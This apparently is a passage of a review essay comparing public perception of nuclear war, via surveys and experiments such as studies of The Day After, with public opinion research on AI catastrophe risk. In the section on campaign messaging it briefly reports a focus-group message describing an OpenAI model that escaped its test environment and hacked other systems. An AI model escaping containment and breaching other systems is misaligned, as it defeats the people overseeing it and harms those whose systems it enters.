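Weber thought people would worry more about a future harm if they could feel its consequences in advance. The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki left photographs, film, medical records, and survivors who could describe what had happened to them and their families, none of which exist for a harm that has only been forecast. One survivor, Setsuko Thurlow, was a schoolgirl in Hiroshima and has told her story to audiences around the world.

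This record proves that a nuclear attack on a city is possible and shows in detail what it does to people, but it doesn't show how likely another attack is. It is also of limited use for understanding what most people now mean by nuclear war, an exchange of hundreds or thousands of weapons, most of them far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. No such war has happened, so beliefs about it rest on models and imagination.

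*Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025) reports that states produced about 125,000 nuclear warheads in the first seven decades of the atomic era and used two in war. The economist Thomas Schelling called this restraint "astonishing" when he received the Nobel Prize in 2005. Most people alive today have heard about a nuclear attack but have lived their whole lives without one. In the experiments that combined warnings with a safe record like this, the safe record often weakened the effect of the warnings.

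### Bleak images and little worry

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of how people, mostly Americans, thought, felt and acted in response to the danger. Most were surveys, and the earliest dated from 1945.

Americans generally considered nuclear war unlikely in the near future. In a 1983 Gallup poll, roughly a quarter thought it very unlikely within ten years, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely. The rest thought it very likely or had no opinion. Over a lifetime, people put the chance at one in three on average in a Pittsburgh survey and one in two in a Chicago survey.

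In 1983, about 70% of people polled rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. When telephone interviewers in Pittsburgh asked people to describe a nuclear war, one answered, "Death. Destruction. Chaos. Survival. Hiroshima." Others mentioned burning buildings, screaming or a barren landscape. The typical answer contained about twice as much abstract as concrete content, and more about ruined places than about injured people. Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, talked almost entirely about human suffering.

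Fiske acknowledges that a brief telephone call may encourage general answers. But people had described similar images in a 1954 survey, so the pattern was not unique to the Pittsburgh interviews or to the politics of the 1980s.

People reported fear, terror and sadness when researchers asked how they felt about nuclear war, but most said they seldom thought or worried about it. A survey question brings the subject up, so a frightened answer doesn't show that the person was frightened before being asked. About 77% supported a freeze on nuclear arms by both superpowers, but most had never signed a petition, written to a politician or given money to an antinuclear group.

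Fiske compares the average citizen to a friend with cancer who has a one-in-three chance of dying from it but rarely worries. The comparison makes people's calm about nuclear war look stranger than it is. For someone who expects to live another 40 years, a one-in-three lifetime chance of nuclear war is about 1% a year, or 10% over the next decade. About one in five Americans dies of cancer, and most healthy people don't think about that every day either.

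Estimates of one in three or one in two were not obviously exaggerated. By 1983, 38 years had passed without a nuclear attack, and Laplace's rule of succession would have put the chance of at least one attack in the next 40 years at about one half. This is only a rough check, because the rule is crude and one attack is not necessarily a nuclear war.

### Numbing, or something simpler?

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, thought people were calm because they had shut off feelings they couldn't bear. He called this psychic numbing. In the donation experiments, the same term means feeling that fails to grow with the number of victims, which can happen without suppression.

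Lifton's explanation is hard to test with surveys, because people who have suppressed their fear give the same answers as people who have none. Some therapists reported deep fear of nuclear war among their patients, but Fiske points out that people who choose a therapist known as a peace activist are not typical of the public.

She offers simpler explanations. Most people pay little attention to politics of any kind, and few believed that anything they did would make a nuclear war less likely. If they were right, it wasn't irrational to get on with their lives. Psychologists who worked on nuclear issues may also have assumed that everyone shared their alarm, and then tried to explain why people didn't show it. Her later review, *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), also discusses the danger of making this assumption.

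The people who did act fit the simpler explanation fairly well. Antinuclear activists thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day, had more concrete images of it, and believed that citizens could help prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought nuclear war was likely and unpreventable but survivable, and reported little worry. Whether people believe they can do something about a danger therefore seems to matter, as does how likely they think it is.

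These are correlations, however, and campaigning may itself give people vivid images and a sense of influence. Some people may also suppress their fear, but low expectations of political influence are enough to account for the inaction in the surveys.

### The Day After

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath. The audience was more than 100 million according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and over 80 million according to *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986). Dozens of research teams studied the film's effects, often by questioning people before and after they saw it. The table summarises their findings, drawn mostly from Fiske's review.

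| What researchers measured | Change after the broadcast |
|---|---|
| How often people thought about nuclear war | More often, but the effect faded after several weeks |
| Expected aftermath | Fewer survivors, less food and medical care, more social chaos |
| Feelings | More worry or hopelessness in some studies, for at least two weeks |
| Views on arms control and defence spending | No measurable change |
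| Action | More enquiries to antinuclear groups, but no flood of letters to the government |

The film therefore changed what people pictured and, for a while, how they felt, but not which policies they supported. Crossen and colleagues surveyed random national samples by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after. They also found no change in views on armaments, though support for President Reagan unexpectedly rose. Perhaps some viewers reacted to a frightening film by rallying behind him.

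Most Americans already supported a mutual freeze, so that support had limited room to grow. The film also recommended no policy. A horrified viewer could decide that the country needed fewer weapons, or that it needed more to deter an attack.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After* and again afterwards. After the broadcast, people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war, yet more of them, especially viewers, intended to take part in antinuclear activities. They also thought themselves less likely to survive a nuclear war, and were less keen to survive one.

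Many of these changes occurred among people who had not watched the film. This could mean that the controversy and news coverage affected everyone, as Schofield and Pavelchak conclude. But their survey had no group that had avoided both the film and the coverage, so it can't rule out that something else changed people's answers. Viewers had also chosen to watch, often expecting to be upset. The research is therefore better evidence of what happened during an enormous media event than of what the pictures did on their own.

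The film was close to a test of Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion that a drama about nuclear war might make such a war seem more likely. The studies in Fiske's review found essentially no effect on perceived likelihood, while Schofield and Pavelchak report that people's estimates changed. Activists picture nuclear war often, and some studies found that they gave it a higher probability than other people did, but one did not. The evidence that the effect in Carroll's election experiment carries over to nuclear war is therefore weak.

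### Accounts of burns and forecasts of famine

In newer studies, researchers randomly assign people to receive a description or not, which removes the problem of viewers choosing whether to watch. Most of these studies measure support for using nuclear weapons rather than fear of nuclear war.

In *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?*, Koch and Wells (2019) worked with the polling firm YouGov to ask Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a foreign country that was trying to build nuclear weapons. Some participants first read what each kind of strike would do to civilians. Of these, 14% preferred the nuclear strike, compared with 22% of those who read nothing about the effects.

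The difference was much larger when people were asked whether they would approve if the president ordered the nuclear strike. In the first group, 67% said yes, compared with 35% in the second. According to a War Prevention Initiative summary of the published research, an explicit risk of nuclear retaliation also reduced support.

The descriptions aroused more sympathy for the victims, but they also corrected a mistaken belief that nuclear weapons kill quickly and painlessly, which Koch and Wells say many people hold. One participant had chosen the nuclear strike because they thought its victims would suffer less than those of a cruise missile. Someone who learns that survivors endure severe burns may change their mind because of that information, whether or not the text frightens them.

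Ingram (2023), in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, tested how people responded to a forecast rather than to an account of known injuries. Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause crops to fail worldwide. Scientists still disagree about how severe it would be. In January 2023, Ingram used an online panel to recruit 1,500 people each in the United States and Britain. Half of each group answered questions about nuclear winter and then looked for a minute at two graphics based on a study estimating that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people.

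Everyone then read invented news reports in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and said how the West should respond. The table shows how many of the 750 people in each group supported a nuclear strike on Russia.

| Country | Did not see the graphics | Saw the graphics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 (21%) | 131 (17%) | About 4 points |
| Britain | 157 (21%) | 135 (18%) | About 3 points |

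Ingram describes these as falls of 16% and 13%, which sound larger because they are relative to the number of supporters. He also calls all the results statistically significant. But by a standard two-sided test, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the American one about 8% of the time, and the British one about 15% of the time, both above the usual limit of 5%. Combining the two countries lowers the figure to about 2%, so there probably was a small effect.

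The fall in American support came entirely from Democrats. The number of supporters among them was 96 without the graphics and 66 with them. Among other Americans, it was 62 without the graphics and 65 with them. Democrats may have found the science more believable, or may have been more willing to change their minds about a war that a Democratic president was managing.

The people who saw the graphics, unlike the other group, had also just estimated how many would die in a nuclear war from blast, radiation and starvation. Part of the effect could therefore come from spending longer thinking about nuclear war rather than from the forecast of famine.

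Neither experiment shows how long such changes last, because people answered straight after reading. *Nuclear weapons risk communication* (2020), a survey experiment on a diverse sample of Americans, tested more practical messages about how to prepare for a nuclear attack. Any such message improved immediate recall of the recommended action, and graphics worked best.

Numbers without any account of suffering can make people more willing to accept a nuclear strike. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 2,957 Americans read about an imaginary war with Iran. They could continue a ground war or end it with a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians, depending on the version. Support for the strike rose with the number of American soldiers it would save. When people later saw both strikes side by side, the one that would kill 100,000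 became more acceptable to them.

The researchers attribute this partly to psychic numbing. However, support that rises with the number of soldiers saved could also come from a calm calculation that puts American lives first. A better test kept the number of soldiers saved at 8,000. People were less willing to bomb when bombing would reduce American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than when it would reduce them from 8,000 to none. That fits the idea that each life counts for less when more are at risk, although people may also have valued preventing every death.

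### Fear since the invasion of Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and threatened to use nuclear weapons, researchers had a reason to measure fear of nuclear war again. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* describes a 2023 study in which Abanoub Riad and colleagues questioned almost 600 university students in Czechia. Around 40% felt depressed at the possibility of nuclear war and thought one was very possible in their lifetimes.

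Students who were more anxious or depressed in general were also more anxious about nuclear war, and those who followed the news more often were more anxious in general. The researchers questioned the students only once, so they can't tell whether the news made students anxious or anxious students followed the news more. Students are also a poor guide to the views of a whole country.

In January 2025, Battistelli and Farruggia asked a representative sample of 802 Italians to choose between two statements. 81% chose the statement that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and using them is always wrong, while 10% chose the one that they are merely more powerful and using them is sometimes appropriate. The question measured moral views, not fear, and neither statement fit people who think nuclear weapons are different in kind but that using them could be justified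 in an extreme case. The 81% is therefore probably too high as a measure of absolute opposition.

Better data are scarce. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, found 256 articles on the subject published between 1987 and January 2024. Only 57, or 22%, used samples representative of the general population, and eight used validated scales to measure feelings. Most articles appeared either around the end of the Cold War or after 2020. It is hard to say whether people fear nuclear war more now than they did in 1983, because researchers asked different groups different questions and did few studies for long periods.

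### Does Hiroshima anchor nuclear fear?

Some people say that the memory of Hiroshima keeps the fear of nuclear war alive and makes it stronger than a forecast could. This is plausible because photographs and survivors would make a disaster easier to recall (availability) and stir stronger feelings about it (affect). But the effect of the bombings is hard to separate from that of weapons tests, films, crises and politics.

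Hiroshima can't explain why concern about nuclear war has risen and fallen, because the bombing was a known past event during both. The historian Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy*, describes how Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons between 1963 and 1980. Fiske reports that the number of surveys on nuclear attitudes, which followed public interest, peaked after events such as the first Soviet atomic test and the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 2016 the FrameWorks Institute titled its study of American public thinking about nuclear danger *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era*. The memory of Hiroshima could still keep concern from falling even lower, but these changes can't show how concerned people would be without it.

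People's images of nuclear war also differ from what happened in 1945. Most residents of Hiroshima survived the bomb, and the city was soon growing again. Yet one person in the Pittsburgh survey expected "nobody left". The share of Americans who rated their chances of survival as poor also rose from 40% to 70% as time passed after the bombing. Larger weapons and a larger Soviet arsenal explain that rise better than memories of Hiroshima.

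Studies of two films allow a rough comparison between the effects of depicting a real nuclear attack and a fictional one. In 1970 Granberg and Faye studied people who watched *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a film about the bombings. Viewers became more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, but their policy views did not change. Fiske found these results strikingly similar to those for the fictional *The Day After*. If seeing real victims had a much stronger effect than seeing actors, the results should have differed more. But the studies took place 13 years apart with different audiences and questions, so comparing them could easily miss a moderate difference.

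Remembering Hiroshima doesn't necessarily make people oppose nuclear weapons. Fiske reports that the typical American thought the bombings had been necessary and proper but rejected any further use. Schelling uses "the legacy of Hiroshima" to mean that nobody has used the weapons since. Regardless of what their citizens remembered, governments may have held back because they feared retaliation.

*Atomic Aversion*, a 2013 survey experiment, found that the American public had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged them mainly by whether they would work. This seems to conflict with the 81% of Italians who said using them is always wrong. Battistelli and Farruggia suggest that ordinary polls record detached opinions, while experiments with invented crises capture emotional attitudes. The questions also differ. It is easier for people to reject nuclear weapons in general than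 in a story where using them would save thousands of their own country's soldiers.

Researchers can also compare countries, since Japanese people grow up with more testimony about the bombings than most others do. Riad's team found signs of greater sensitivity among some students from countries with a history of nuclear attacks or accidents, including Japan. But the team surveyed students at Czech universities, so the sample probably included few from Japan, and the 2011 Fukushima reactor accident could also explain their sensitivity. Even a large difference between countries could come from schools, politics or nearby nuclear threats.

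An experiment could separate these influences better. Researchers could give one group a survivor's account of Hiroshima, another an equally vivid account of an imaginary attack, and a third a plain forecast with the same number of deaths. They could then measure fear, estimated likelihood and policy views immediately and again months later. If the true account had the strongest and most lasting effect, that would be good evidence that it matters whether a disaster really happened. Koch and Wells compared people who received a description with people who did not, as did Ingram, and the film studies examined one film at a time. None of these studies compared a real attack with an equally vivid invented one.

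## Surveys and message experiments on AI catastrophe

Because no AI catastrophe has happened, surveys about it measure how people respond to a description. For some respondents, the survey question is the only description they have ever thought about.

### Where AI falls on dread and unknown risk

In the surveys that put nuclear hazards at the extreme of dread, people rated them on the same scales as bicycles, pesticides and dozens of other hazards. A rating is hard to interpret without such comparisons. The survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how predictable AI's consequences are for society. This question comes close to measuring one part of unknown risk, but we learn little from an answer of 2 without knowing how the same person would rate pesticides.

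Studies that place AI among other hazards on the classic scales seem to be rare. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes AI as typically new and hard to control, but bases this on theory and earlier research, not its own measurements. If this is right, AI is high on unknown risk and on at least one part of dread risk, which would put it somewhere near nuclear reactors. That is a reasonable guess, but the same reasoning would probably have put nuclear war high on unknown risk too, and people rated its effects as well understood.

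AI's position also depends on what people are asked to rate. "AI" covers both a chatbot that helps with homework and a system that nobody can switch off, and people may see these as differently as they see X-rays and nuclear reactors. "AI catastrophe" is narrower, but its definition already includes mass death or the end of human control, so people who rated it as fatal, catastrophic and uncontrollable might only be repeating the definition. Their ratings of gut-level dread would be more informative.

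Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete a sentence beginning "AI is like". Between May 2023 and August 2024 they collected 11,790 usable answers from samples that closely matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. Common answers compared AI to a tool, a brain, a god or a thief. The researchers used language models to score how warm and competent each answer made AI seem. The answers generally portrayed AI as both warm and competent, and they became warmer over the period.

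However, the question asked for a metaphor for how AI works, so even someone who fears a takeover might compare it to a brain. The answers suggest that catastrophe isn't the first thing most people associate with AI, but they don't show that people are unafraid of it.

### Perceived risk and support for regulation

In the classic surveys, people wanted stricter regulation of hazards that scored high on dread. Researchers have found a similar link for AI using other measures. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development and banning advanced systems. Support was also higher among people who trusted the government, and lower among those who trusted AI companies or AI itself.

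This finding comes from comparing people who judge the same hazard differently, whereas the older one came from comparing hazards. So it avoids the problem with averages that Sjöberg raised about the psychometric surveys. But it is about perceived risk in general, so it can't show whether dread has its own effect.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) comes closer, because it includes a question about control, which is part of dread risk. People who feared that AI might become uncontrollable were also more concerned that regulation was insufficient. Either concern could lead to the other, since someone who thinks governments are doing too little has a reason to expect AI to get out of hand. The best predictors of support for legal requirements included people's opinion of whether existing European rules go far enough, which is unsurprising because the two questions are nearly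 the same.

Part of people's worry about AI may also have little to do with AI. Rafe and colleagues sorted 5,255 American respondents to a Pew Research Center survey into four groups by their pattern of answers to nine questions about AI risks. The most worried group, which they named "Extreme Alarm", made up 29% of the sample. The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious its members considered driving hazards in their communities, such as speeding and drunk driving.

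Rafe and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people's worldviews shape their judgments of many risks at once. Some people may also choose the more serious answer to any question about danger. Under either explanation, high concern about AI partly reflects a respondent's worldview or answering habits, and the label "Extreme Alarm" does not establish that 29% of Americans fear extinction.

### Concern and priority

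Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI in various polls that name this danger, and that this share has held steady. They also report that the public considers catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. These findings are compatible because people can be concerned about a danger they consider unlikely, as a parent can be about meningitis.

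Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Of those surveyed, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, almost the same as the share concerned about losing control. So asking people whether they are concerned hardly distinguishes the end of human control from AI's effect on relationships.

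People did distinguish between dangers when the same survey asked about priorities. They considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, among others. Trippenbach and colleagues call this ranking unprompted, but they also describe AI as low on a list of problems. If people were choosing from a list, they didn't have to think of AI themselves, and even fewer might have named it without the list.

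Online searches also suggest that few people think about the subject unprompted. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement received wide publicity, but according to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" have remained extremely low. People may have read the news without searching for more, so the low search volume is better evidence of low curiosity than of low concern.

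Respondents can easily agree that AI, pandemics, nuclear war and a dozen other things should all be global priorities, because they don't have to choose which of them should receive less money.

People also seem to worry more about a risk when it is named. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, asked 139 students, mostly in computing and data science, how concerned they were about 12 named risks, such as loss of privacy and autonomous weapons. The students also rated ten uses of AI in which a risk was present but not named, such as a home assistant that learns its owner's habits. They were much more concerned about the named risks than about these uses.

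The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because "loss of privacy" describes only a harm, while a home assistant is also useful. The students who saw more risk in these products were less willing to use them, as we would expect from the affect heuristic. A question about extinction similarly leaves out anything people like about AI.

### Two per cent or one in 30 million

Answers to questions about probability can depend enormously on the format, even though such questions might seem more precise than questions about concern. The evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament from June to October 2022 on threats to humanity. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe how specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future, explained and debated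 their estimates. According to Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part, and the institute also surveyed college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States.

The 912 graduates first gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample instead filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance". This time they also saw ten events with known odds, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The table shows the median answers.

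| Who answered | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Public, as a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |

The public's two estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction differ by a factor of 600,000. The first is 6,000 times the chance that lightning will kill a given person, and the second is one-hundredth of the lightning risk.

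We can't tell which answer is closer to what people believe, and many may have no definite number in mind. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% or 2%, since people rarely use fractions of a per cent. After seeing examples as low as 1 in 10 million, the same person may think such numbers are normal answers. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

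People's estimates for ordinary causes of death also depended on the number they heard first, but the average estimate for botulism changed only about fourfold. Most people have much less information to use when they estimate the chance of extinction.

The relative size of the estimates changed far less. The public's median for AI was 40% of its median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second. Changing the starting number affected the estimates of deaths in much the same way. A survey may therefore be a fair guide to whether people fear AI more than an engineered virus, even if the probabilities they give mean little.

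Quoting the 2% without the format that produced it would be a mistake. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270. A writer could use the first figure to argue that the public considers AI among the greatest dangers, or the second to argue that it considers the danger negligible. Depending on the figure, the public appears either five times more worried than the superforecasters or more than 100,000 times less worried.

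The institute tested the second format only on the public. Experts who had thought about their estimates beforehand are probably less swayed by examples, but the test didn't measure how much less. The experts also weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, where extinction risks are a common topic.

A change over time is easier to interpret than a single figure, provided the wording, format and type of sample stay the same. If the median answer rose from 2% to 6% in a few years, people would probably have become more worried, even though neither figure could be taken literally.

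### Headlines about extinction

Surveys can't show how warnings affect people, because worried people may seek out warnings. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, avoided this problem by assigning headlines at random. They tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

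Researchers ran three experiments on an online panel in 2024. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic risk, another read about its immediate harms and another about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in tone.

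The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least this large, corrected for the number of comparisons.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Average change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
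| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The correction is necessary because the researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if all were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test.

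The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The average would rise by the same amount if one person in four moved up a point and the rest stayed put. On the ten-point scale, the change was only about half as large relative to the scale's length, and it could be due to chance. The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. The only sign that they did was a drop of 0.42 in May, which did not recur in June.

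It is less clear whether the headlines made people think a catastrophe was more likely. The question about capability asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, which combined what AI will do with what it could do. A person can learn that AI could in principle escape human control and still think that it won't. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and about impact.

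In the June experiment, all groups rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact. People probably don't believe that a catastrophe for humanity would matter no more than misinformation or lost jobs. The scale itself may hide the difference, because someone who gives job losses an 8 out of 10 has only two points left for everything worse. The result also resembles the experiments in which fear stopped rising after about 100 deaths.

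The second experiment asked how people felt about AI and whether they supported regulating it, but the main article reports no results for either and describes no follow-up. The experiments therefore give good evidence that a few headlines can change what people think AI is capable of, but no evidence that the change lasts or leads people to want anything done. Another weakness is that the control group was given nothing to read, so some of the effect could come from simply reading about AI.

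### Talks, videos and long debates

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk, discussion and question session about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, held at Harvard University in March 2026. Eighty-nine people answered the same questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority was already 93% before the event and rose to 96%.

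People with little prior familiarity with the subject changed their estimates most, with 60% raising them and nobody lowering them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. With 89 people divided by familiarity, some of these groups must have been small. The event had no control group, and people who had just listened to an argument for an hour or more may have felt they were expected to give a higher number.

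The 50% also can't be compared with the 2% from the survey of graduates. The Harvard question included severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and it asked people to assume that AI development continues unimpeded. Its respondents had also chosen to attend an event about the end of humanity.

An earlier study of Americans and Dutch people, described in *Paper Summary*, also questioned people before and after showing them media items, such as a video of a warning by Elon Musk. As with *The Day After*, people became more aware of the risk, but their support for a policy response, in this case military involvement in AI development, did not increase. However, military involvement is only one possible response, and not an obvious one.

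People who already have a considered opinion are hard to persuade. In the forecasting tournament, experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger and colleagues report that the two groups debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, which may have weakened the debate. Still, the contrast with the Harvard newcomers suggests that the effect of a message depends heavily on how much the listener has already heard.

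### Messages in competition

Campaigners often want to know which message works best, and this is a different question from whether a message works at all. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

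Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most population groups. They came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk isn't an effective theme for engaging the public. Their test can't establish this, because participants only compared messages with each other. Even if all 18 messages made people more willing to sign a petition, one theme would still rank last. The study did not measure beliefs before and after, or require anyone to sign anything. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single badly written one can change its average a good deal. For example, one unpopular message about a chatbot therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

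Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the result: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The message test measured none of these. The headline experiments and the Harvard event also count against a strong version of the first reason, because people who read or heard about extinction did not generally dismiss it. But Trippenbach and colleagues are mainly concerned with getting people to act, and someone can accept that a danger is real without doing anything about it.

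Lack of personal experience doesn't fully explain the ranking either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, although hardly any participants can have lived through such an attack. These weapons are at least familiar from history and the news. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that *The Day After* succeeded because people in 1983 knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Yet the film had no measurable effect on opinions about arms control.

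Some campaign advisers now suggest discussing everyday harms before catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages on AI risk. The firm recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turning to future catastrophes. It reports that this sequence worked with men and women of both political leanings. Focus groups without random assignment can't show whether the order mattered or whether one part of the sequence accounted for the whole effect.

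### Scenarios people can picture

Many accounts of AI catastrophe are hard to picture. Trippenbach and colleagues mention swarms of tiny machines that take people apart molecule by molecule, and an AI that outcompetes humanity with projects nobody can understand. Trying to imagine the invented disease made it seem less likely when its symptoms were hard to picture. Trying to imagine these scenarios could have the same effect, though a finding about an illness on campus may not apply to the fate of humanity.

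Films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* may make a machine takeover easier to imagine than many real dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that images from these films make the danger look like fiction. This would fit Pachur's suggestion that people consider where an example came from. If people discount examples from films, vivid fiction makes a catastrophe easy to picture without making it seem likely.

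Another approach is to have people write about their own lives as if a future policy or danger had become real. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that helps them do this. The system mostly supplied concrete details, and people added feelings and their own point of view. The topics were science funding and satellite cybersecurity, not AI catastrophe. Writing the stories made these subjects feel closer, even for people with a low opinion of AI.

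Writing a story changed policy attitudes much more for satellite cybersecurity than for science funding. For satellite cybersecurity, the effect was 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading a short description, and 0.67 compared with writing about something unrelated. An effect of 0.54 means that the average person who wrote a story would score higher than about 70% of those who read the description. For science funding, the effects were 0.16 and 0.10, and the second was small enough to be due to chance.

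Perhaps few people already had an opinion on satellites, much as the newcomers at Harvard had no settled view of AI. If that is the reason, personal stories about AI catastrophe might have a much larger effect on people who have never considered the subject than on those who have. The study by Ashkinaze and colleagues also shows that a danger can feel closer, but it does not show that people think the danger is more probable.

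A detailed story can mislead people about probability, because each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step believable may still think the whole sequence is likely. Carroll's election experiment suggests that imagining the sequence could strengthen that impression.

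Readers who reject the story can make the opposite mistake. They may notice a weak step, decide that this particular catastrophe won't happen, and conclude that there is little to worry about. But AI might cause a catastrophe in ways the story leaves out, and these are easy to overlook, like the causes missing from the shortened chart of car faults.

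## What daily use of AI and its reported accidents teach people

People know AI catastrophe only from descriptions, but many use AI itself. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024.

Someone who has read that AI might end human control, but has used a chatbot a thousand times without harm, is like the factory worker who has read that noise damages hearing but still hears well. In the laboratory, safe experience often weakened the effect of a warning. If the same happens with AI, we would expect heavy users to worry less about catastrophe than light users, and each user to worry less as harmless uses add up.

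The comparison with the laboratory is imperfect, however, because there every safe round came from the same gamble as the rare loss, so a long safe record was at least some evidence of how likely the loss was. Warnings about AI catastrophe mostly concern systems that are more capable than today's chatbots and act with less supervision. Chatbots writing emails without mishap is poor evidence about such systems, but people may still think of "AI" as one thing and feel reassured.

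Using AI isn't entirely harmless either. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes a May 2026 survey in which 39% of American users of language models said they were becoming too dependent on them for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. These experiences could make people warier of AI, but they involve small, personal harms and give little information about catastrophe.

### Do people worry less the more they use AI?

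Gallup and Microsoft surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries. Optimism outweighed concern overall, but people in Western countries were very worried (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano* reports that 74% of Americans who had heard of AI were worried, the highest share of any country surveyed. In the worried countries, though, daily users of AI were the least afraid.

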